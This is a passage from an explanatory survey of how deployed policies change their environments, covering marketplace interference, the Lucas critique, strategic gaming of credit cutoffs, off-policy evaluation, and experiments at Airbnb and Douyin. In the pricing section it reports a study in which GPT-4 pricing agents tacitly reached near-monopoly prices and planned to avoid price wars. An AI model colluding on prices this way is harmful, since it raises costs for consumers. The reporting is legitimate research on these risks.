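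The error should depend on how scarce the supply is. Where nearly every listing gets booked, guests who avoid a high fee leave room for others who will pay it, so the two groups of listings end up with similar bookings. Where many listings stay empty, guests can all choose the cheaper ones. The estimated interference share is 12% in areas with many searches per available night and 29% in areas with few. These estimates fit the explanation, but their margins of error are 12 and 15 points, and the difference between the shares is not statistically significant.

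These numbers are rough, even though obtaining them took millions of listings. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, put the share at 32.60%. It also reported a second meta-experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts. The point estimate was 54.16%, but the experiment had too little statistical power to distinguish it from zero, partly because many hosts ignore the suggestions.

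The Airbnb figure also covers only one part of the response term. In six days, guests can switch between listings, but hosts have little time to notice other hosts' prices and adjust their own. In the month before the experiment, only about a fifth of hosts had searched for listings in their own area. A permanent fee increase would give hosts more time and more reason to react.

### Why trials in matching markets overstate effects

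The errors so far have gone in the same direction, and Bright, Delarue and Lobel (2022), in *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices*, prove that this pattern is systematic in one important class of markets. They study platforms that match supply to demand themselves, as a ride-hailing company does when it assigns drivers to passengers. The platform collects requests for a while, then solves an optimization problem to find the most valuable set of matches. A treatment such as a discount changes how many requests arrive. If it raises demand from every type of customer, or lowers it for every type, then in a large market a standard trial never understates the size of the global effect and generally overstates it.

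One of their examples shows why. It has one type of passenger and six types of driver, and one driver of each type becomes available per unit of time. A match with the best driver is worth 2, with the next best 1, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Without the discount, 1.5 requests arrive per unit of time, and with it, 5.5. The platform uses the best drivers first, so the total value is 2.5 without the discount and 3.91 with it, a true global effect of 1.41.

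In a trial that offers the discount to half of the passengers, 3.5 requests arrive per unit of time, and the matches have a total value of 3.63, or an average of 1.04 per request. The standard estimate multiplies this average by the four additional requests that the discount would generate. The result is 4.14, almost three times the true effect. The estimate is too high because it assigns each new request the average value of a match, although the good drivers are already taken.

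An additional request contributes its marginal value, the amount by which the best achievable total would rise with one more request. In optimization this is called a shadow price, and the platform's matching software already calculates it. At 3.5 requests, the next one would go to the fourth-best driver and add 0.25. Bright and colleagues use this figure in place of the average, which gives an estimate of 4 × 0.25 = 1. This is below the correct value of 1.41, but much closer to it than 4.14 is.

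They prove that in a large market, when half of the customers get the treatment and the treatment moves demand in one direction, the shadow-price estimate is never further from the truth than the standard one. Its variance is also no larger, which is unusual for a bias correction. With other splits, it can do worse. In a simulation based on New York taxi trips, it came close to the true effect. The method requires that the treatment change only the number of requests and that the platform match both groups' requests in the same way. It would not work for Airbnb, where guests choose for themselves.

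### Does the bias lead to wrong decisions?

A company running a trial often wants to know only whether to launch the change, and an exaggerated estimate may still lead to the right decision. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines this for a platform with a limited number of listings. Customers arrive one at a time and are less likely to book when fewer listings are free. The platform randomly assigns customers to the old or new version, compares their booking rates, and declares an effect if a conventional test is significant at the 5% level.

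Johari and colleagues prove that ignoring interference does not cause extra false alarms if the change being tested pushes bookings in the same direction however many listings are free, as a simpler checkout page probably does. In their model, if the global effect of such a change is zero, it has no effect in any state of the market, so both groups behave identically and the usual test has its usual error rate. The test also detects real effects more often than one based on an unbiased estimate, because the biased estimate is larger and the variance of any unbiased estimate grows exponentially with the number of possible states of the market. A company that only wants to know whether such a change has an effect may therefore do better without a correction.

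The bidding assistant shows that this result does not extend to every market. The assistant helps its users at every price, and a trial of reasonable size would show a large positive effect, but its global effect on winning is zero. It falls outside the model because all 500 flats sell with or without it, whereas in the model a higher chance of booking always produces at least a few more bookings overall. In a nearly full market, that increase can be tiny. The decision to launch then matches the sign of the true effect, but the gain may not cover the cost of the launch. Johari and colleagues agree that a company needs an unbiased estimate when it has to weigh benefits against costs.

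The uncorrected test is less reliable for changes that help in some market states and hurt in others, such as a pricing rule that charges less than the old one when many drivers are free and more when few are. In numerical examples, Johari and colleagues show that the test can perform arbitrarily badly for such changes, with both more false alarms and more missed effects. Many algorithmic policies are of this kind because they are often designed to adapt to the state of the market.

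Interference can be a bigger problem when measuring profit than bookings, because it can make a profitable price increase look unprofitable. Suppose a platform charges 100 for something that costs it 60, and sells 100 units a day. If it charged 101 everywhere, it would sell 98, and profit would rise from 4,000 to 4,018. But if it tests the new price on half of its listings, some customers switch to the cheaper half. For every 100 units previously sold, it now sells 97 at the higher price and 101 at the lower one, for profits of 3,977 and 4,040, so the increase appears to reduce profit. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) finds such reversals plausible for budget listings on Airbnb in Boston, using published estimates of how guests respond to prices. If the listings are even slightly too cheap and guests switch readily between them, a standard experiment makes a further price cut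 look profitable.

### Marginal reforms and large ones

Researchers can sometimes work out the indirect effect from logs of a single market state, without a price experiment. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) proves this for markets where a known rule allocates scarce places or goods, such as school admissions and auctions. The result covers marginal reforms, which are very small changes to an existing policy.

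Imagine a school that admits applicants in order of their test scores until it is full. This year the cutoff is 70. A random half of the applicants received coaching, which made them 10 percentage points more likely to get in. Years later, they earn an average of £300 a year more than the uncoached applicants. But the number of places is fixed, so each applicant who gets in because of coaching displaces someone at the cutoff. The analyst can estimate how much the displaced applicants lose in earnings by comparing applicants who scored just above 70 with those who scored just below. Suppose the first group earns £2,000 a year more.

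The analyst then subtracts £2,000 from the earnings of every admitted student, as a charge for the place, and compares coached and uncoached applicants again. The difference is now £300 − 0.10 × £2,000 = £100. This is the gain to the whole population per additional student coached, when coaching expands slightly. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers call a person's outcome minus such a charge the equilibrium-adjusted outcome. Analysts can use it to evaluate any small reform of the same policy, including one that targets particular groups. They do not need to know how far the cutoff moves, because each additional student admitted displaces exactly one other.

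The £2,000 figure applies to students who score 70. If the school system coaches everyone and the cutoff rises to 75, some students who scored 72 or 74 will lose their places. Every student with those scores who wanted a place this year got one, so the records contain no case of a student with 74 points who had to go elsewhere. That student might lose much more than £2,000 by missing out, or nothing at all. Even with the marginal reform, nobody has observed how the students it displaces would do without a place, but when the change is very small, the analyst can use students just below the cutoff as a substitute, assuming they are nearly the same. The logs contain no comparable group for students several points above the cutoff.

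This is the coverage problem from off-policy evaluation, and the usual checks miss it here. The logging policy coached a random half of the applicants, so the logs contain many coached and uncoached students at every score, and the importance weights for universal coaching are only 0 for uncoached students and 2 for coached ones. But the logs lack a combination of student and school that the market produces in response to the new policy, which never chooses that combination directly.

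Lotteries are an exception, because if the school filled its places by drawing names, its records would include both winners and losers with every score. A reform that brought in more applicants would lower everyone's chances, but the logs would still cover every kind of case, so analysts could evaluate even a large reform. Bright and colleagues can likewise estimate the effect of a full rollout by rerunning the matching software with the demand scaled up. The estimate is unbiased in a large market but can be badly wrong in a small one. The method works because the platform already knows what each possible match is worth to it, whereas a school system does not know what each student would earn after attending each school.

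Arkhangelsky and Rutgers reach this result under generous assumptions. They assume that the analyst knows the allocation rule and sees every application in full, that applicants do not change their applications for tactical reasons, and that students do not affect one another in the classroom. Relaxing any of these would require further assumptions. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers conclude that every claim about a large reform has to extrapolate from the local effects.

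Extrapolation can fail badly in the ride-hailing example. At the logged level of 1.5 requests, one more request is worth 1. Extrapolating from that value predicts a gain of 0.4 for a policy that raises demand to 1.9, which is exactly right. For a policy that raises demand to 5.5, it predicts a gain of 4, but the true gain is 1.41. Bright and colleagues show that the global effect is the sum of all the marginal effects from nobody treated to everybody treated. Logs from one state of the market provide only one of these effects. A company that increases the treated share in steps can measure the marginal effect at each step, if the market has time to settle between steps.

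In the flat example, extrapolation from ten users gives the right price of £360,000 only because the bids are evenly spread and the number of flats is fixed. In a real city, some owners who would not sell at £300,000 would put their flats on the market at £360,000, and some buyers would rent instead. Records from when ten people had the assistant contain no sales by those owners.

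## When people, firms and other algorithms adapt to the policy

A flat owner who refuses £300,000 but accepts £360,000 applies the same rule to both offers, which is to sell if the price is high enough. Only the price has changed, so an analyst who knew every owner's rule could predict the new market. But suppose owners learn that the bidding assistant's users will go £60,000 higher than before, and start turning down first offers. Their rule has then changed, so even an analyst who knows exactly how they used to respond to each price will get the forecast wrong.

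### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem when they used historical data to advise governments. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that the statistical relationships in such data reflect decisions people made under the policies of the time. People decide how much to save, charge or invest partly based on what they expect the government to do. When the government changes its policy, people change their decisions, and the old relationships no longer hold.

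The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. For years inflation varies around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist studying these records finds unemployment of 4% in years with 4% inflation and 6% in years with none, and predicts that a steady 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. It does at first, but once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, so the response term is +2 points. The economist would have made the same mistake if the central bank had set each year's inflation by lottery, because people would still have expected 2% on average.

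Lucas concluded that economists should estimate things that do not depend on policy, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use them to predict how people would behave under a new policy. Models built this way need assumptions, for example about how people form expectations, and a wrong model can forecast worse than simply extrapolating past patterns.

The critique also does not establish how much a relationship will change. If inflation is 3% for a single year, few people revise their expectations, and the old curve is still roughly accurate. Historical relationships are often stable enough to use when people do not notice the new policy, gain little by reacting to it, or have already adjusted to similar policies. The Bing test of ad reserves met the first two conditions.

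### Gaming a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of reaction as a game with two moves. First, a decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. Then each person can change their features at a cost. Those whom the rule already accepts change nothing. The others make the cheapest change that would get them accepted, if it costs less than acceptance is worth to them. The decision-maker wants to accept the right people, judged by their original features, and so has to anticipate these best responses when choosing the rule. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents could then buy books that nobody reads to get their children admitted.

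Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those who score 60 or more repay their loans, and the others default. The lender gains £100 from each borrower who repays and loses £300 on each who defaults. Until now it has ignored the score and approved a random half of applicants, so its records cover every score. It is considering a new policy of approving everyone who scores 60 or more. From the records, an analyst predicts 400 loans, no defaults and a profit of £40,000.

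A loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, and raising the score, for example by moving money between accounts, costs £50 per point. An applicant therefore gains by raising the score to the cutoff if it is less than 20 points away. Once the lender publishes its cutoff of 60, the 200 applicants with scores between 40 and 60 all raise them to exactly 60. The lender now makes 600 loans, 200 of the borrowers default, and it loses £20,000 instead of earning £40,000.

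Most of the lender's records are still informative. Applicants below 40 cannot profitably reach the cutoff, and applicants above 60 have no reason to change, so the records describe both groups correctly. Scores between 40 and 60 disappear from the new applications. The misleading records are those at the cutoff, because applicants who scored 60 used to repay and now usually default. The importance weights can't be used to detect this, since every approved applicant above the cutoff has a weight of 2.

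The lender can do better by setting the cutoff at 80. Applicants with true scores between 60 and 80 then raise their scores to 80, and nobody below 60 finds it worthwhile. The lender approves the 400 people who will repay and earns £40,000. But the records imply a profit of only £20,000 at 80, half of what they imply at 60, so an analyst who relied on them would have wrongly advised against the higher cutoff. The higher cutoff also leads 200 good applicants to spend an average of £500 each to get loans that they would have repaid anyway. Hardt and colleagues' decision-maker cares only about accuracy and ignores this cost.

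To choose the right cutoff, the lender has to know what a point costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the cost has a simple form, as it does with books or points at a fixed price, an efficient algorithm can learn a rule that is almost as accurate as possible. For costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, proves a similar intractability result for finding rules that are only locally optimal. A lender that does not know the costs could keep refitting its rule to the latest applicants, and the theory of performative prediction covers the effects of this repeated refitting.

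The lender could also keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues note that this is a common defence in credit scoring, but rules leak, outsiders can infer them from past decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

In this model every change is gaming, meaning that it alters a person's features but not their likelihood of repaying. People can also respond to a rule by improving. For example, applicants who raise their scores by paying off other debts may become more likely to repay. If all 200 of the applicants who reach 60 became reliable borrowers, the lender would earn £60,000, more than the analyst predicted. Because a default costs three times as much as a repaid loan earns, the response term is positive only if more than three quarters of them improve. The lender can't find this proportion in its records, which show that people with higher scores repay more often but not what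 happens when someone raises their score.

### Listeners who try to train an algorithm

The applicants in the example know the rule exactly and respond perfectly. Users of a music service have only a vague idea of how it chooses songs, but Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, found that these users adapt too. Designers of recommendation systems usually assume that a user's reaction depends on the song, not on the algorithm that picked it. Cen and colleagues tested this assumption with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs.

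The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told a third group neither. In reality, everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same pool.

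Since the songs came from the same distribution in every group, all importance weights are 1, so an analyst with records from one group would predict the same number of likes and dislikes in the others. But participants who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time. A promise of personal recommendations added 3.6 ratings and 3.0 quick skips per session. A music service that switched from learning from likes to learning from listening time could therefore see ratings fall by almost half and wrongly conclude that its users had lost interest.

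Cen and colleagues randomized the instructions, so the instructions caused the differences. But participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted rather than trying to shape their recommendations. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. Participants who were told about listening time rated fewer songs than those who got no information, although their instructions did not mention ratings. Participants who expected recommendations also used the pause, back and skip-ahead controls more, although no instructions mentioned them.

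Information about what the algorithm tracked did not affect people who expected personal recommendations noticeably more than it affected the others. This result fits the strategic explanation less well, because those people had more reason to care what was tracked. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already had beliefs about such algorithms from services like Spotify. In a survey, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour on the platforms they use, and some said they ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones. These answers make it plausible that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but a ten-minute experiment with explicit instructions is a poor guide to its size there.

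### Rivals who stop undercutting

Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied its effects using price records from every station in the country between 2016 and 2018. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in pricing. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures shifted abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Over half of the 3,323 adopters they identified appeared to switch in the spring or summer of 2017.

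The clearest results come from postcodes with exactly two stations. Average margins did not change where only one station adopted the software, but where both did, they rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, compared with postcodes where neither did. The increase began only about a year after the second station adopted. Stations in postcodes where both adopted also became no more likely to follow a rival's price rise, but more likely to match a price cut immediately, which leaves the rival little to gain by undercutting.

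An analyst with records only from places where one station had adopted the software would have predicted that it has no effect on margins. That prediction was correct as long as the other station kept setting prices the old way. Even a trial at both stations would have shown little if it had ended within a year. The response term is positive for the stations, and drivers pay higher prices as a result.

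The causal claim has several weak points. Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so Assad and colleagues could not simply compare them with other stations. They instead used differences in adoption between brands, assuming that a brand's head office encourages its stations to adopt for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. This assumption would fail if the same head offices made other changes to pricing at about the same time. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 places with two stations, and some of the classifications may be wrong. The estimate has also varied. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase at 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report almost 40% for places with two or three stations where all of them adopted, in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The journal version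 by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) kept the main finding that margins in such places rise only if every station adopts.

These records cannot show what the software was doing, and higher margins do not prove that it had learned to avoid competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) could observe the software's behavior more directly because they ran the market themselves. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. The researchers told them to maximize long-run profit. Each agent could see its own sales and both firms' past prices, but the two could not communicate.

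An analyst who relies on a rival's logged prices can overestimate the profit from a price cut, as a calculation with this experiment's demand formula shows. Each unit costs 1 to make. If both firms charge 1.90, each earns 33.7 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.70 while the other stays at 1.90, the firm that made the cut earns 40.0. An analyst who uses the rival's logged prices to evaluate the cut will therefore recommend it. But if the rival matches the cut, each firm earns only 30.4.

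In this market, two firms that each chose the best price for a single period would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt repeated an instruction to focus on profit and led to profits close to the monopolist's. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more and led to lower prices. A firm might well consider this difference in wording harmless.

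The agents also wrote plans for the next period, some of which were about avoiding price wars. To test whether such text affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup on average, and it fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting the rival. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

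These experiments give strong evidence about how the agents behave in a simple simulated market, but much weaker evidence about markets in which people can intervene. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence that pricing algorithms encouraged collusion in an experiment where human participants chose whether to use one. Participants often overrode the algorithm's decisions or undercut its prices, which discouraged further adoption. The paper notes that the experiment could understate the risk of collusion, because firms that believe such algorithms are profitable would be more likely to adopt them.

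### Cover letters that no longer reveal effort

A tailored job application used to show an employer that the applicant had put effort into it. Economists call this a signal, and it works as long as good applicants find it easier to produce than bad ones do. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened to this signal when applicants began using AI to write applications. The data come from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample has about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job.

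Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67 did. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because among the workers they hired, each additional point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. Workers who spent more time on a proposal also tended to tailor it more and do better work.

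In April 2023, the platform introduced an AI tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. An analyst who fitted a hiring rule to the earlier records would expect the average worker with an AI-written proposal to be about 12 percentage points more likely to earn five stars. But in the data from March 2024 onwards, the score no longer predicted five-star work at all. Employers noticed the change, and the value they placed on one standard deviation of the score fell to $14.85. The time workers spent on an application still predicted good work nearly as well as before. But employers cannot see this time, and with the AI tool, workers who spent longer submitted less tailored proposals.

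The lender's problem would get worse in the same way if gaming the credit score became cheaper. If each additional point cost £5 instead of £50, even an applicant with a score of 0 could reach 100 for £500. No cutoff would then separate good borrowers from bad ones, and the lender would need other information.

Galdin and Silbert also estimate how losing the signal affects who gets hired, using an approach similar to the one Lucas recommended. They estimate workers' abilities and costs and employers' preferences from records before ChatGPT, then calculate how both sides would behave if written proposals carried no information. In this simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes in the real market, and the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how workers choose effort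 and prices.

The evidence that the signal lost its value is more direct, but it comes from a comparison over time, and other things also changed. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the types of jobs and workers may also have changed. Galdin and Silbert cannot see who used AI outside the platform, and they have ratings only for hired workers. The later data include only 1,659 of these workers, compared with 8,185 earlier, but chance is unlikely to explain the weaker relationship, because the upper end of its 95% interval is about 0.5 percentage points per point of score, far below the earlier 1.7.

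This is only partly a case of active non-stationarity, because employers' hiring policies did not cause ChatGPT's release. But employers had rewarded tailored proposals for years, which gave workers a reason to write them with AI as soon as they could.

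## When past decisions leave a lasting mark on the environment

For employers, the release of ChatGPT was an outside change. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call this passive non-stationarity, and they call changes caused by the policy itself active non-stationarity. Hybrid non-stationarity combines the two. For example, demand for air ambulances in a war zone rises and falls with the fighting, whatever the dispatcher does, but each flight also wears out the aircraft.

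### A robot with motors that wear out

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the active kind with a robot that does one task a day, by either walking or running. Walking earns a return of 8, and running earns 10 because it finishes the task sooner. But running also wears down the motors, which lowers later returns from both. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 5%.

| Day | Running, if the robot has run every day so far | Walking, if the robot has run every day so far | Walking, if the robot has always walked |
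|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 9.50 | 7.60 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 9.03 | 7.22 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 8.15 | 6.52 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 6.30 | 5.04 | 8.00 |

On any single day, running earns a quarter more than walking, so an operator who compares the two day by day will always choose running. After ten days, a robot that always runs has earned 80.3 and one that always walks has earned 80. But the running robot can now earn only 6.0 a day by running or 4.8 by walking. After 20 days, the running robot has earned 128 and the walking robot 160.

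Now suppose the robot has run for ten days, with just enough walking mixed in to reveal what walking would have earned on each day. An analyst wants to know what it would earn by walking for the next ten. Ordinary off-policy evaluation averages over the whole log and predicts 6.4 a day, which is too high because the motors are now worn. An analyst who notices the decline might extend it into the future and predict 4.8 on day 11, 3.0 on day 20, and an average of 3.8. That is too low because the decline ends once the robot stops running. It would actually earn 4.8 on each of the ten days.

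The error can also make the more harmful policy look better. If the robot has nearly always walked, running earned 10 on each of the few logged days when it happened, so the analyst predicts that 20 days of running will earn 200. Running actually earns 128, which makes the response term −3.6 per day, while walking would have earned 160.

### Forecasting how performance will change

Chandak and colleagues propose OPEN, a method that forecasts a target policy's future performance from a single long history. It first uses importance weights to estimate what the target policy would have earned on each past day, given the state of the motors that day.

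Next, OPEN estimates how that performance would have changed from one day to the next if the target policy had been in use all along. The logging policy caused the changes in the log, so OPEN also applies the importance weight of the first day in each pair of consecutive days. If the target policy always walks, this discards every pair that began with running. Walking's return fell by 5% in those pairs and did not fall in the rest. Finally, OPEN fits a rule that predicts tomorrow's performance from today's and applies it repeatedly to forecast future performance.

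The double weighting requires a lot of data. If the logging policy walked on a random 10% of days, a day of walking has a weight of 10 and two in a row have a weight of 100. A log of 2,000 days contains only about 20 such pairs. The daily estimates are therefore very noisy, and noise in the input to a regression tends to flatten the trend it finds. OPEN corrects for this with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is related to the true performance but not to the error in its estimate. The previous day's estimate can serve as one. Chandak and colleagues prove that if tomorrow's expected performance is a linear function of today's, the fitted rule converges to the true one as the log grows.

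All of this assumes that any changes in the environment follow a fixed pattern. A day of running must have the same kind of effect next year as last year. Past performance must also be enough to predict future performance. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a motor that wears down with no visible effect until it breaks. Its past returns are level, so OPEN would forecast level returns right up to the breakdown.

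They tested the method in four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine weakens the faster it is driven, insulin dosing for a patient whose body changes regardless of treatment, and a fleet of air ambulances. Each log covered 2,000 episodes, and the task was to predict the next 200. A standard importance-weighted estimator became more biased as the environment changed faster. An earlier method designed for passive change usually did better, but not as well as OPEN. In the robot simulation, the logging policy mostly walked and the target policy ran more often. OPEN correctly predicted that the target policy's returns would fall faster after deployment than they had during the logged period.

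The insulin simulation is perhaps the most informative test, because performance there need not follow a simple rule, and OPEN still did well. But past decisions cause no lasting change in that simulation. When the environment did not change, the standard estimator did best, and when it changed fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely. OPEN also gives a single number with no confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues write that using it unmodified where safety is at stake "would be irresponsible".

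### Stock and capacity that later users find gone

The robot's motors never recover, but many effects of past decisions fade. When a customer books a holiday home, for example, nobody else can book it until the stay ends. In *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, Farias, Li and colleagues (2022) study trials in which a treatment uses up shared stock or capacity and so changes the state that later users meet. They call this Markovian interference, after Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Unlike interference through prices, it passes from each customer to those who arrive later.

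For example, suppose a website lists one holiday home. On a day when the home is free, someone books it with probability 20% if the site shows its old page and 30% if it shows a new one. An occupied home becomes free with probability 50% each day, so stays last two days on average. Over 1,000 days, the old page produces 143 bookings and the new one 188, so the true gain is about 45.

The website tests the new page by showing one of the two pages at random each day. During the test, the home is free on two thirds of days, and on those days the booking rate is 10 percentage points higher with the new page. The simple comparison therefore predicts 67 extra bookings per 1,000 days. This is 1.5 times the true gain, because the comparison does not account for customers who arrive during the extra stays and find the home taken.

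Farias and colleagues propose a correction that credits each decision with its later consequences as well as its immediate result. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward expected from taking that action and then following a given policy. (When a process never ends, researchers subtract the long-run average reward from each period's reward so that the total stays finite.) The difference-in-Qs estimator averages the difference between the Q-values of treatment and control over the states that occur during the trial, assuming that all later decisions follow the trial's own policy.

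In the example, the home takes one booking every six days during the trial, and each booking occupies it for two days. On average, a booking displaces a third of a later one, so each extra booking is worth only two thirds of a booking. The estimate is 67 × 2/3, or about 44, close to the true gain of 45.

The difference-in-Qs estimate is not exact, because it assumes that bookings are displaced at the rate seen during the trial, when half of the visitors saw each page. If everyone sees the new page, the home is busier and a displaced booking is more likely. The error is larger for bigger changes. If the new page had raised the booking rate from 10% to 40%, the true gain would be 139, the difference-in-Qs estimate 133 and the simple estimate 200. Farias and colleagues prove that if a treatment changes the probabilities of moving between states by a small amount δ, the bias of their estimator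 is at most proportional to δ². The bias of the simple comparison can be proportional to δ, like the effect itself.

An unbiased alternative is to treat the trial's data as a log and use off-policy evaluation to estimate the value of showing everybody the new page. But this has to account for the states that the new page would bring about, which may be rare in the log. The estimate depends, roughly, on stretches where nearly every customer happened to see the new page. With an even split, the chance that ten customers in a row all see it is 1 in 1,024. In a version of the example with *N* homes, Farias and colleagues show that the variance of any unbiased estimator grows exponentially with *N*. The variance of difference-in-Qs grows no faster than *N*, and that of the simple comparison does not grow. Accepting a small bias therefore greatly reduces the variance.

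*Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) extends the idea from effects over time to effects between neighbours in a network. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) applies it to rules for deciding which customer to serve next.

### High-definition livestreams at Douyin

Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, wanted to know whether letting creators stream in high definition would increase the time viewers spend on the app. It could switch the feature on for only some creators, but each viewer would then see both kinds of stream. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study with engineers from Douyin's parent company, treats a viewer's limited time and attention as the shared stock.

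In the simplest example, a viewer will watch a high-definition video for up to 20 minutes and an ordinary one for up to 15, but always leaves after 30 minutes in total. The first video gets 20 or 15 minutes, depending on its type, and the second gets the remaining time, whichever type it is. High-definition videos therefore appear to gain 2.5 minutes each on average, but the true effect is zero because the total is always 30 minutes.

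Difference-in-Qs is easy to calculate here. For each video, the analyst counts all the time from its start to the end of the session, instead of only the time spent on that video. The first video gets 30 minutes whatever its type, the second gets the remaining 10 or 15 whatever its type, and the estimated effect is zero. The analyst needs to know only what the viewer watched and for how long, not how tired or interested the viewer is, which is a big advantage over methods that need a full description of the state.

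Farias and colleagues implemented the estimator on Douyin's experimentation platform, but to protect users' privacy, their published results come mainly from a simulation calibrated to Douyin's data. In the simulation, viewers watch each high-definition stream for longer but become more likely to leave as their watching time adds up, and the net effect is slightly negative. The table shows results for one effect size with 100 million simulated viewers, as percentages of total watching time without the feature.

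| | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.50 | |
| Simple comparison | +2.95 | 0.17 |
| Unbiased off-policy evaluation | −0.50 | 32.01 |
| Difference-in-Qs | −0.49 | 2.03 |
| Difference-in-Qs, doubly robust | −0.49 | 0.03 |

The simple comparison is precise, but it has the wrong sign and would lead Douyin to launch a feature that reduces watching time. Off-policy evaluation is right on average, but its standard deviation is 64 times the size of the effect. Even the basic difference-in-Qs estimate is too noisy to be useful here. The doubly robust version first predicts the rest of each session with a crude regression on the time already watched, then corrects that prediction using the actual outcomes. This removes nearly all the noise. It still could not reliably measure the smallest effect in the study. When the true effect was −0.01%, its average estimate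 was −0.05%.

The basic version is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed share of treated videos. When the simulated platform treated 50.1% of videos and the analyst assumed 50%, the basic estimate for the same feature averaged +4.43%. The basic version counts the rest of the session again for every video, so a tiny imbalance between the two groups adds up to a large error. The doubly robust estimate hardly changed, at −0.48%. Such small errors are common in practice, for instance when a new feature crashes for a few creators and their videos disappear from the trial. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) reports a related refinement that cut the typical error in a ride-sharing simulator to 64% of a basic difference-in-Qs estimator's error.

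Farias and colleagues also give a version for ordinary logs, where the logging and target policies can be any two rules that use the same actions. It approximates the target policy's value by starting from the logging policy and adding a first-order correction for later consequences. This estimates part of the response term without a new deployment, but it includes only changes that show up within a session. The estimate misses the effect if creators start streaming more often because high definition is available, or if the recommendation algorithm starts to favour their streams.

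The method also works best when effects are short-lived. The study's bound on the error grows with the cube of the session's length, though the actual error may be much smaller. Douyin has hundreds of millions of short sessions to average over, whereas the robot's whole working life is one session, and its log contains only part of it.

### When the rules themselves depend on the policy

In all these examples, the environment follows the same rules whichever policy is in use. A day of running always causes a 5% loss, and an occupied home is always unavailable. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) drops this assumption. Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment by the reward that each action earns in each state and the probabilities of the next state. The paper lets both depend on the deployed policy. For example, pedestrians may cross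 the road differently once they know how self-driving cars react to them, so the same braking decision can lead to a different result.

The theory has two notions of a good policy. A performatively stable policy is the best one for the environment that it brings about. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when each policy is measured in its own environment. An example from Mandal and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows how far apart these can be. There are two actions, A and B. If the policy chooses A a share θ of the time, A earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and B earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. (A farmer who grows beans on some of the land faces something similar, because beans enrich the soil for wheat.)

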